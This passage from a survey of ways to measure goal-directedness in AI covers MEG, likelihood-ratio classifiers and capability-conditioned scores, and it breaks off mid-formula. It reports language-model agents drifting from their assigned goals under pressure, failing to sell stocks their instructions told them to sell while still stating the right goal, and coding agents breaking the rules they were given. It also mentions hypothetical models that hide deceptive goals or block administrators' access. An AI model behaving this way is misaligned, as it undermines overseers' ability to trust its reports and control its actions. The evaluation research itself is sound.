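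The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. If a system is strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure, MEG will be misleadingly low. Recording an outcome as a yes or no can give a different score from recording it in detail. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend thinking of MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

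MEG also covers only the situations that a policy reaches. Two policies that differ only in their first move can receive very different scores because that move takes them to different parts of the environment. For the same reason, MEG can't distinguish the mouse that wants cheese from the mouse that turns right out of habit while the cheese stays in place. Measuring MEG after deliberately changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues would, might distinguish the two mice, but MacDermott and colleagues left this for later work.

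They hoped their measure would help researchers and companies track how goal-directed language models are. They also pointed out that scoring a model against the text it writes would reveal little, because any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model chooses each token from 100,000 options and always gives the same 100-token reply, it would score 100 × ln 100,000, or about 1,151 nats, whether the reply was a sound travel plan or gibberish. A useful target would have to lie outside the text, such as the files an agent changes or the place it reaches.

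Nobody seems to have published a MEG score for a language model. The closest study is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B moved through small mazes one step at a time, with four possible moves and full knowledge of the map. The paper cites MEG, which would have suited such a simple environment, but scores the model by comparing its moves with an optimal policy. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which Everitt co-wrote, also uses a different measure, comparing models' performance with their capabilities. The experimental evidence for MEG therefore still comes from CliffWorld.

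### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the most detailed criticism of MEG in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections are technical and concern unusual versions of the mouse-and-cheese example, while others would apply to almost any behavioral measure.

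In one version there is no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the cheese, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. MEG gives the opposite result, because a policy scores zero for whatever it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote but reply that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviors are still equally goal-directed toward the cheese. They do all score the same, but a score of zero means that none of them provides evidence of a goal. The reply would be stronger against a measure that divided each score by the highest one possible, which MEG doesn't do. MEG does miss some behavior that looks goal-directed, though. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid seems to want cheese, but it scores zero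 unless the observer also looks at what it does when there is cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move, and accept that MEG may already handle this case. It does, since the stone has only one available action and the logarithm of one is zero. Then they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They doubt that the rule about influence covers this case, because the mouse's choice affects where it goes, even if every route has the same utility. The rule may not apply as MacDermott and colleagues state it, since it requires that there be no causal path from the decision to the utility. But the score is still zero. If both directions have the same expected utility, the most random policy that achieves it is the random baseline, so the same proof holds. The observer could get a positive score by choosing a utility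 function that depends on the direction in which the mouse falls in, but that would be a different goal.

Their objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only to get hold of it. Cream cheese might satisfy it, or legal ownership. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Their example for language models, a model that tries to block administrators' access to the server it runs on, raises the same kind of questions. MEG can separate two goals if they predict different actions in the environment under study. Otherwise it gives them the same score, and its propositions offer no other way to choose between them. The theorem on instrumental goals guarantees that some intermediate steps will score at least as high as the final goal, and in CliffWorld, a narrow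 goal can score higher than the one an agent was trained on. MEG is therefore better at estimating how goal-directed a policy is than at identifying its goal. Experimenters can separate more goals by changing the environment, for instance by offering the mouse two kinds of cheese, but they can test only the distinctions they have thought of.

Rajcic and Søgaard then put a second mouse in the grid. Each mouse can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they decide at the same time. Each decision now depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which the diagrams behind MEG don't allow. If the mice compete, one of them may move away from the cheese as a bluff. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG's propositions don't cover these cases because they all concern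 a single decision-maker. If each mouse instead reacts to the other's previous move, the loop disappears, and an observer can treat the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the first one's environment. This takes no more computation than any other environment of the same size, but the score then holds only for that particular opponent. That is a serious restriction for a language model that works with people and other models, because they adapt to what it does.

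Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, which they take as a sign that very different internal states can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence about language models, since the networks were tiny and the classifiers were given only the weights, not the networks' activity during a task. It also doesn't count against MEG, which uses only behavior.

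They conclude that measures of goal-directedness describe how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded much of this when they wrote that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. But observers who choose the same environment, variables and utility functions will get the same MEG value. Whether that makes MEG objective depends on how strictly one defines the word. MEG is at least compatible with Dennett's view that the patterns are real.

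Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study goal-directed behavior in realistic simulations with many agents, looking for features such as persistence without first deciding what the goal is. They acknowledge that simulations may not cover every way people will use language models in the future. They don't consider the existing measures fundamentally misguided, and could accept them as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions openly and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable.

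## A likelihood ratio between goal-seeking and random policies

To compute MEG, an observer has to supply a utility function or a class of them. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that needs neither. It compares two ways of producing a policy, one that optimizes for a randomly chosen goal and one that ignores goals. A policy's score is how many times more likely the first is to produce it than the second. Orseau and colleagues made a similar comparison between agents and devices, but here a trained classifier estimates the ratio, which makes the measure easier to apply to larger systems.

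The proposal grew out of a project that Richard Ngo mentored. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) described an earlier version in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*. They accepted that every policy is optimal for some reward function, which was the basis of Shah's objection. But some policies are optimal for many more reward functions than others, and the new measure uses that difference.

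### Three ways of drawing a policy

Take an environment with 10 states and four actions in each. A policy that fixes one action for every state is one of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible policies. Xu and Rivera draw from them in three ways:

1. *Uniform policy sampling* picks a policy at random, with the same probability for each. The result differs from the random baseline, because the policy keeps taking whatever action the draw assigned to a state.
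2. *Uniform reward sampling* first gives every transition from one state to another a random reward between −1 and 1. It then picks a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for those rewards.
3. *Uniform sparsity sampling* does the same but gives rewards to only some of the transitions. The others get zero or almost zero.

In its basic form, the score is

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policies)

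The numerator can also use sparse rewards, with either of the other two methods in the denominator. To allow for mistakes, the full definition draws a random tolerance ε and accepts any policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best.

Xu and Rivera argue that a goal-directed policy should do well on many reward functions, because this indicates that it can generalize across tasks. That argument is doubtful for the policies they define, because a policy that is optimal for many reward functions still takes the same actions under all of them, unlike the mouse that heads left once the cheese has moved.

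### From the ratio to a classifier

Nobody can calculate G directly for a large environment, because there are too many reward functions to go through. Tiny changes in the rewards can also change which policies are optimal. If two roads to a bridge are equally good, making one a penny better rules out half of the previously optimal policies.

Xu and Rivera instead imagine flipping a coin. On heads they draw a policy using random rewards, and on tails they draw one uniformly. After many flips, they train a classifier to look at a policy and estimate the probability p that the coin came up heads. By Bayes' rule,

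p = 0.5 · P(π | random rewards) / [0.5 · P(π | random rewards) + 0.5 · P(π | random policies)]

The halves cancel, and rearranging gives

G(π) = p / (1 − p)

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the environment with 10 states, uniform sampling produces any given policy once in 1,048,576 draws, so a score of 4 means that reward sampling produces this policy about once in 262,144 draws. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 1, which is no evidence either way. A probability of 0.2 gives a score of 0.25.

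Scores become unstable when the classifier's probability p is close to 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 raises G from 99 to 999. Xu and Rivera suggest multiplying the ratios from two easier comparisons instead. If a policy is three times as likely under sparse rewards as under ordinary random rewards, and four times as likely under ordinary random rewards as under uniform sampling, its score for sparse rewards against uniform sampling is 12.

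The formula is exact only for a perfect classifier that uses all the information about the policy. A classifier whose only input is how often a policy stays in the same state gives the same score to all policies that stay equally often, even if they differ in other ways.

### Sparse rewards and simple goals

Xu and Rivera expect sparse rewards to favor far-sighted policies. Two couriers illustrate why. One earns a little for every street she rides, while the other earns nothing until she delivers the parcel. The first can do fairly well by picking whichever street pays most, but the second must ride many unpaid streets before she earns anything, so a policy that works for her has to take distant consequences into account. MacDermott and colleagues make a related point about small goal regions.

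Xu and Rivera also offer what they call a loose argument that short-sighted policies will score low. They reason that if a large immediate reward justifies an action, many other policies will take the same action, so each is only one of many candidates. But those policies agree about one state, and the definition requires a policy to do well in every state. When every transition has its own random reward, there is almost always only one optimal policy, so the argument doesn't show that short-sighted policies are rare.

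Sparsity is also their substitute for simplicity, which Vanessa Kosoy measures by program length. The 2023 version of her definition, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, counts the bits needed for the goal and the beliefs together:

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

As in her earlier version, K is program length, and the minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π on the utility function U. This version adds M, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealized computer that can run any program. The choice of M determines the agent's initial beliefs, because environments with shorter programs on M get more weight.

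A computable policy's score, g, can't be much higher than the length of its description in bits. Kosoy therefore suggests, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, reading g as roughly the number of those bits that contribute to the policy's agency. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, has an infinite score.

One reader objected that some powerful optimizers would score low. Suppose a goal takes 200 bits to write down and a general program for searching through plans takes 500. A policy that combines the two is at most about 700 bits long, so its score for that goal can't be much above 500. Letting the program search through vastly more plans might add only a few bits. Kosoy agreed that the objection was important and called the present version a toy model. She replied that a realistic version would also count the computing time a policy needs.

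Kosoy hoped the measure would also help recover an agent's goal. She conjectured that if AIXI-like agents with two different utility functions behave identically, the functions must be nearly equivalent. This turned out to be false as stated, because if an agent never chooses some action, setting the utility of everything after that action to zero doesn't change the agent's behavior.

Sparsity is easier to work with than program length, but the two can disagree. "Leave the parcel anywhere north of the river" is short but rewards delivery to hundreds of addresses. A list of five unrelated addresses is sparser and takes longer to write down. Another difference is that Kosoy scores a policy by the one goal that explains it best, while Xu and Rivera add up the probabilities of all the reward functions that could have produced it. A policy that perfectly serves one simple, demanding goal and no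 other could therefore score high on Kosoy's measure and low on theirs.

### Ten states, four actions

For their first experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments with 10 states and four actions each. Actions had deterministic outcomes, and at least one action in every state left the agent where it was. Rewards were discounted by 10% per step. They computed an optimal policy in half of the environments, picked a random policy in the other half, and trained classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of policy without seeing the rewards.

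Of the several policy features tested, the most useful was whether the policy stayed in the same state forever. The second was the number of states the agent could reach directly from the states it visited, and the third was how long it took to enter a repeating loop. Optimal policies stayed in the same state less often and visited better-connected states. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method.

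These features make sense because at least one action in four leaves the agent where it is, so a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average. For an optimal policy, staying is useful only where it brings a high reward. Xu and Rivera connect the result to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who found that optimal policies often keep their options open and described this as power-seeking. But a classifier can succeed at this task without detecting a goal, simply by detecting that random policies get stuck.

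The same classifiers failed to separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary random rewards. "Sparse" here meant that about half of the transitions carried a reward on average, and Xu, Ngo and Soto had found that the two kinds of reward gave almost equal scores. The toy experiment therefore supports the comparison between reward-seeking and random policies, but it provides no evidence that the measure can detect sparsity, and the language-model experiment depends on that ability.

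### A taxi that drives the wrong way

Xu and Rivera then moved to Taxi, a simple game in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. It has 500 states and six actions. They trained 50 policies with rewards in 1% of the states and 50 with rewards in all of them. This time their classifiers could tell the two groups apart, so they tested the classifiers on policies they hadn't used in training.

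Adding a search through future moves left the policies' goal-directedness ratings about the same, though it should have raised them. When Xu and Rivera randomly replaced about half of the actions that left the taxi in place, the classifiers rated the altered policies even more strongly as products of random rewards than they had rated the originals.

Another test used John Wentworth's definition of long-term coherence. A policy is coherent if values can be assigned to the states, with no rewards along the way, so that the policy always moves toward the best value available. A policy that moves from A to B and back to A fails, because B would have to be worth more than A and A more than B. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each trained taxi policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the broken policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

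Xu and Rivera also swapped the actions in pairs, which in Taxi exchanges north with south and east with west, but a taxi that was staying in place still does. The ratings didn't change, and they concluded that the classifiers were probably detecting how often a policy stayed in place. *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, an earlier post from the same project, reported ratings that matched intuition on a similar set of tests, including policies scrambled into loops. Xu and Rivera describe the Taxi results as inconclusive and question whether Wentworth's definition is the right standard, because a taxi agent's own value estimates fitted his equation less well as training went on. That may excuse the first failure, but a taxi that always drives the wrong way should score lower by any reasonable standard.

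### From sparse rewards to sparse losses

In the last experiment, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, on solutions to math problems. They were interested in how much feedback training provides. Ordinary language-model training corrects the model at every token, and they speculate that such dense feedback could produce a capable model that isn't goal-directed.

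Xu and Rivera's dense version of fine-tuning scored the model's prediction of every token in a solution, while the sparse versions scored only one random token, or ten. They then trained a classifier on the models' activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text, to distinguish sparse from dense training. They trained the classifier on models fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and tested it on models fine-tuned on another set, Orca Math.

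The classifier rated the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token models and then the dense models. A second classifier, trained only on ten-token and dense models, also rated the one-token models as more sparsely trained than the ten-token ones. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy above 70% for the dense loss, and changing the random seed made little difference. The classifier had evidently learned something that carried over from one set of math problems to another.

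It is much less clear that this had anything to do with goals. A sparse reward forces an agent to choose early actions for the sake of later results. In this kind of fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the correct text before it, so its earlier predictions have no effect on what it has to predict next. Nor does scoring a random token change what the model should learn. In a solution of 100 tokens, each token has a 1% chance of selection, so the average sparse loss equals the average over all 100 tokens, which is the dense loss. Both methods push the model toward the same predictions, but the sparse one does so with more noise. (One passage in the paper describes taking the last tokens instead. The averages would then differ, but the model would still be completing a solution that someone else had written.)

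Noise could also explain the order of the ratings, because the signal from ten random tokens is less noisy than the signal from one token and noisier than the signal from all tokens. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting general effects of fine-tuning, and that they haven't shown it works on other types of models.

They found further support in direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The classifier labeled a model trained this way as sparse with about 66% accuracy. They count this as tentative confirmation because the method updates the model once per sequence. But *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* contains the opposite guess, that such models would not look very coherent, because the method has no explicit reward function.

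A better test would separate the goal from the training method. Researchers could add noise to dense training until it was as noisy as sparse training. If the classifier then labeled those models as sparsely trained, it would be detecting noise. They could also train two models to pursue the same distant outcome, one with frequent rewards and one with a single reward at the end. A classifier that detects goals should rate the two alike if they behave alike, and should rate a sparsely trained model that pursues nothing lower. Its ratings should also predict behavior, such as whether a model looks for another way to reach an outcome when the first one fails.

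Such a link to behavior is especially important because the language-model version no longer measures behavior. The classifier worked from the policy in the toy environments and in Taxi, but with LLaMA it works from activations. Two models that write identical text could therefore get different scores, and computing a score requires access to the model's internals. Xu and Rivera presented the work as a poster at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. No replication or follow-up of the language-model experiment seems to have appeared since.

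## Scoring how well a model reaches and keeps an assigned goal

The most direct way to test a language model's goal-directedness is to give it a goal and see how far it gets. Rauno Arike and Elizabeth Donoway began doing this in the summer of 2024, mentored by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They first scored how well models reached a goal, and then how well models kept to a goal when pressured to pursue another.

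### Ability to steer the world

Arike and Donoway published *[Interim research report] Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* in July 2024, after four weeks of work. They define goal-directedness as a model's ability to steer the world toward a particular outcome, and they divide it into an intention to achieve a goal and competence at achieving it. They acknowledge that people usually mean intention when they talk about goal-directedness, but they put more weight on competence because an agent that can't achieve its harmful goals is less dangerous than one that can.

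That is a good reason to measure competence, but a high score doesn't show that a model is applying more of its ability to the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a later paper by Everitt and his coauthors, instead judges each model against its own capabilities.

Arike and Donoway hoped to replace the single score with several, based on six abilities that Richard Ngo considers necessary for goal-directedness:

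1. Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world.
2. Planning: it considers a wide range of possible plans, including long ones.
3. Consequentialism: it chooses among those plans by the value of their outcomes.
4. Scale: its choices take into account effects that are far away or far in the future.
5. Coherence: it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best.
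6. Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change, instead of repeating the same behavior.

Each ability is a matter of degree, and a system can have some without the others. Ngo thought that a GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around traffic jams, while a calculator probably has none of the six abilities. He meant the list to describe how a system thinks. In his view, one can't work out the goals of a system that makes mistakes without examining its reasoning. Arike and Donoway based a test of behavior on his list. Their tasks did not yet cover all six abilities and mostly tested planning and, to some extent, flexibility.

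### Negotiating and running a business

In the negotiation tasks, the model gets a budget and a list of items, and it tries to buy the items for less than they are worth. Another language model plays the seller and accepts or rejects each offer. There are ten tasks:

- Two vary the budget, which is 50% more or 50% less than the items' total value.
- Three include unusual goods: illegal or unethical items, things nobody can buy, such as the solar system, and abstractions, such as a summer's breeze.
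- Three tamper with the descriptions, by adding irrelevant information, warning the model that they are wrong or misleading, or making them absurd.
- One tells the model that some of the items are useless in its surroundings, though their value stays the same.
- One tells the model that the seller accepts only offers above the asking price.

In the business tasks, the model has to choose the most profitable set of decisions that it can afford. There are twelve of these:

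- Three have fixed profits. The model chooses among several profitable options on a limited budget, picks at least one option from a list of losing ones, or decides what to do when management expects it to choose the losing options.
- Four have uncertain profits, so the model has to calculate expected values. In one of them, only bad bets fit the budget and the best choice is to decline them all.
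- Five attach a drawback to the profitable options, which may be ethically questionable, harmful to outsiders, contrary to the company's values, emotionally difficult for a human, or illegal.

Arike and Donoway tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o. A model that chose at random would score about 0.5 on the business tasks, because it would have to pick the worst options on purpose to score 0. GPT-3.5 Turbo did significantly better than random, and GPT-4o did significantly better still. Much of the difference came from basic mistakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than five errors per run, mostly by going over budget, while GPT-4o averaged fewer than one.

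Five of the business tasks also had a version in which an early choice restricted later ones. In one, choosing an option that cost more than $4,000 left the model with only small projects, each earning $100, for the next five quarters. GPT-3.5 Turbo described this restriction correctly but still concluded that it should start with an expensive option. GPT-4o avoided those options to keep later choices available. The need to plan ahead lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores significantly but noticeably affected GPT-4o's on only two of the five tasks.

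Both models failed the negotiation task in which the seller accepted only offers above the asking price. According to the instructions, paying more than the asking price would lose value, so the best strategy was to keep making low offers or leave without buying. The models made high offers anyway. They may have been imitating an ordinary negotiation, in which the buyer eventually buys something.

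### When the profitable choice is wrong

GPT-4o did badly on two of the business tasks, one where the most profitable choices went against company values and one where they were illegal. Arike and Donoway suggest that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to avoid causing harm, which made it harder to get the model to maximize profit unconditionally. In the negotiations, GPT-4o was also more reluctant than GPT-3.5 Turbo to buy illegal or unethical items.

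A low score on these tasks could mean that GPT-4o wasn't very goal-directed, or that it was pursuing a different goal. The second explanation is more likely, because GPT-4o handled similar calculations well when nothing was wrong with the profitable option. One could check by looking at what it chose instead. If it consistently picked the most profitable of the acceptable options, a utility function that rewards profit and penalizes wrongdoing would predict its behavior very well. If it chose haphazardly, the conflict probably just disrupted its pursuit of profit. Arike and Donoway don't break down the choices this way.

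Harmlessness training doesn't fully explain the pattern either, since GPT-4o apparently did well when the profitable option was only ethically questionable or harmful to outsiders. Respecting company values may be a reasonable interpretation of what the company wants. The illegal task is harder to interpret because the interim report describes it in two ways. In the results, the model learns that it will face no consequences for breaking the law, but in the list of tasks, the illegal choice will cause the model's shutdown while the company faces no repercussions. If the list is right, a model might refuse because it can't earn profit after a shutdown.

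### Another capability benchmark?

In the comments on the interim report, one reader argued that Arike and Donoway were mainly testing how effectively a model satisfies a goal when prompted to. The reader thought this looked like a general test of capability and was unsure what it would add to existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which uses real software problems. The reader would have preferred to know whether models are goal-directed without such prompting, whether training on human feedback changes this, and how models handle conflicting goals.

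Arike and Donoway replied that their benchmark would add a breakdown of goal-directedness into separate abilities, such as instrumental reasoning, coherence and generalization to unfamiliar environments. They had concentrated on whether models achieved their goals because that was easy to score. They also thought intrinsic goals would be hard to study and less relevant to their main concern. They were mainly concerned that models would become more goal-directed as they grew, and that someone would then train them on long tasks. A benchmark of abilities could give a warning without anyone having to identify a model's intrinsic goals.

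The two sides also disagreed about written reasoning. The reader thought that experiments with prompted goals were useful mainly as an early warning of models that pursue goals without writing out their reasoning. The other side replied that the most advanced models might still need written reasoning for complicated plans, which would make it worth studying in its own right. The reader agreed that these were the main points in dispute and asked for a specific story of the catastrophe the research was supposed to prevent. The other side described a very capable model that shows no sign of misalignment in standard tests but is good enough at pursuing goals to develop deceptive ones and hide them.

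The reader was largely right about the 2024 results, since budget errors and bad arithmetic lower a score whether or not a model is committed to its goal. The replies also rely on an assumption, explicit in one of them, that a capable model with intrinsic goals would also pursue goals from its prompt, because developers train models to follow instructions. According to that reply, the evaluations would have a major limitation if this were wrong. GPT-4o's two bad results are a reason to doubt this assumption, since something it had learned in training seems to have made it pursue its given goal less.

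### Goal drift

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies one aspect of goal-directedness: goal drift, an agent's departure over time from the goal it was given. In the paper's simulation, the agent manages stocks for a fictional company called Apex Capital. Its system prompt, a set of standing instructions, gives it a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step represents a quarter, in which the agent can use software tools to buy and sell stocks. Some stocks are profitable but have high emissions, and others have low emissions but earn less, so the agent can't use the same money to pursue both profit and low emissions.

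The researchers put pressure on the agent in two ways. In some runs, it receives news about more successful competitors and emails from unhappy investors or employees. These messages contain reasons to adopt the competing goal but never an order to do so. If the agent starts to buy the wrong stocks, it receives favorable news about the change. In other runs, the researchers use the system prompt to instruct the agent to pursue a temporary goal first, such as making profits until the fund exceeds a certain size, and then to return to its main goal. The agent has to check the fund's size and notice when to switch back.

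Each run has a matching baseline run, in which the agent starts with no stocks and faces no pressure. Let φ be the amount invested in stocks that serve the main goal, divided by the total amount available to invest. The score for drift through actions is

drift = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_pressure)

If the agent invests 80% of its money in the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. After a temporary goal ends, the researchers also measure drift through inaction, which is the agent's failure to sell stocks it no longer needs. This score is the share of the final portfolio still in those stocks minus the same share in the baseline run, with negative values again set to zero.

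Because drift is measured against a baseline, a score of zero doesn't prove that a model is pursuing its goal. A model that ignores its goal and always divides its money equally between the two kinds of stock will score zero. The formula can also make random variation look like drift, because it sets negative values to zero before averaging. Suppose a model's investments under pressure are 10 percentage points above the baseline in half of the runs and 10 below in the other half. The average change is zero, but the average drift score is 0.05.

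### How far the models drifted

The experiments tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 20 pairs of runs per experiment. When the prompt simply stated the goal, 30 quarters of pressure produced drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit and 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. Also telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and completely ignore the other one nearly eliminated the drift.

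Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted the most from the profit goal under the simple prompt, with drift scores above 0.9. This is a problem for any measure that equates goal-directedness with competence. The drift may reflect a reasonable interpretation of a vague instruction, because a human fund manager would also listen to investors who complained about pollution. The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value, so the low adherence could again come from a competing goal.

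Switching back from a temporary goal was harder, even with the stronger prompt. The temporary phase lasted 2 to 64 steps, or about 3,000 to 91,000 tokens on average, and the researchers scored the next 10 steps. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal, without any outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through actions in any of its 240 runs.

Arike and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet's adherence in their hardest setting as nearly perfect for more than 100,000 tokens. But in that setting, after 64 steps of the temporary goal and with investors urging it to keep making profits, it scored 0.72 for drift through inaction. It bought the right new stocks but kept a large portfolio of high-emission ones, although its prompt included an instruction to sell them. When the researchers asked it at the end of each run which goal it was following,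 it always named the correct one. Checking only its stated goal and new purchases would therefore not have revealed the failure, which was obvious from its portfolio.

### Habit in a language model

The researchers then tried to find out why a longer temporary phase led to more drift. They considered four explanations:

1. The system prompt might simply be too far back in the text. When they replaced the temporary phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token, most drift scores fell substantially.
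2. The portfolio might have become too complicated. They kept the portfolio but deleted the agent's record of the temporary phase, and the scores no longer rose with the length of that phase.
3. The agent might be copying its earlier behavior. They replaced its earlier actions with random strings of characters, and the more of these it had seen, the more it drifted.
4. Some models might be better at reminding themselves of the main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted more when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini.

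They conclude that copying, which they call pattern-matching, is the main cause. However, they call the evidence from the random-string experiment only suggestive, and most of its correlations were not statistically significant. The deletion experiment is more convincing because the agent had the same stocks to sell and lacked only the record of its own past behavior.

An agent that keeps buying profitable stocks after its instructions change to call for low emissions is like the rat that takes its old route out of habit. The experiments that only apply pressure can't reveal this habit, because an agent can resist the pressure simply by repeating what it did in the first quarter.

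### Follow-ups in 2026

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the original test on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. These models showed practically no drift from the profit goal under 30 steps of pressure, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. But the prompt was even more explicit than the strong prompt from 2025, so the result doesn't show how the newer models would respond to a simple statement of the goal.

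Their drift scores are also not comparable with the earlier ones. At each step t, they calculate

drift_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

An agent with 60% of its budget in the right stocks and 40% in the wrong ones scores 0.4. One with 60% in the right stocks, 20% in the wrong ones and 20% in cash scores 0.3. The score can return to zero if the agent corrects itself, whereas the earlier score for actions added up all investments since the start of the evaluation. The new formula has no baseline for what the agent would have done without pressure, so it measures how well the agent is serving its goal at that moment rather than how much its behavior has changed.

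Menon and colleagues then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In a harder version, where the temporary goal lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within 10 steps of taking over. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had.

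A model's obedience to the system prompt over later messages was a poor predictor of its resistance to drift. The researchers tested obedience by adding a user message that directly contradicted the goal in the system prompt. The two GPT-5 models always kept to the system prompt. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, but it was one of the models most prone to inherited drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, but they resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in several other tests.

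In another paper from the same group, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at competing goals. Coding agents worked through 12 programming requests under a rule that favored one value over another, such as a rule to write passwords directly into the code for convenience. In half of the experiments, the code included comments with arguments against the rule. The researchers also ran every experiment with the opposite rule. An agent that breaks rules only because it loses track of them should break both about equally often.

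GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more likely to break rules that conflicted with privacy or security. When GPT-5 mini was given a rule that put efficiency ahead of security, along with comments favoring security, its violation rate rose from 0% at the start to 100% by the ninth request. The third model, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, sometimes did the opposite and abandoned privacy for more useful data.

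This design separates weak pursuit of one goal from strong pursuit of another better than the interim report's did, but not completely, because the arguments on the two sides may not have been equally persuasive. One comment in favor of privacy claimed that auditors had found a critical violation and that the company could face major fines. An agent that believed this might break the rule because it thought its employer would want it to.

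### Drift and legitimate adaptation

Tracking a model over time partly solves a problem raised in 2024, which is that a single performance score can't rule out a lack of basic skill as the cause of failure. If a model trades well at first or in a baseline run and badly later, a lack of basic trading skill doesn't explain the decline. But long tasks also demand more of a model's capabilities, such as finding an old instruction among thousands of lines of text. A model that names the right goal but fails to sell the stocks that conflict with it may be failing at the task without having changed its goal.

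Persistence also isn't always desirable. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which an agent orders the queue in an emergency room and has to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. At each step, critical patients have a 20% chance of dying, and the administration sends messages urging the agent to treat the sickest first. The drift score is the fraction of possible ordering mistakes that the agent makes, where a mistake means placing a patient ahead of someone who should come first under the insurance rule. Most of the newer models stuck to the rule. An agent that starts to put the sickest patients first counts as having drifted, and it would get the same score if it made the same mistakes because it was confused about the rule.

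Measuring *goal drift* requires a standard for which changes are acceptable. An agent may be right to change its priorities after receiving new intelligence, but not to pursue a mistaken interpretation of its orders. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), no general criterion exists, and the proposed measures are still early and not standardized. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes correcting drift during a task with a second agent that learns to detect it and intervene. Its designers consider this difficult because drift develops gradually, through actions that each seem plausible at the time.

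## Comparing a model's performance with what its own capabilities allow

Delivery times alone don't show whether a slow courier lacks ability or motivation, but her employer could find out by testing her on each part of the job. If her times for finding the address, riding there and climbing the stairs add up to twelve minutes, a lack of ability doesn't explain why she usually takes thirty.

Tom Everitt, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this idea to language models in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (April 2025). They ask to what extent a model uses its capabilities toward its given goal. Their measure, capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), lowers a model's score only when it does worse on a task than its own skills would allow, so a model isn't penalized for lacking a skill.

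### The formula

GD(π) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_π*c] − E[R_π₀])

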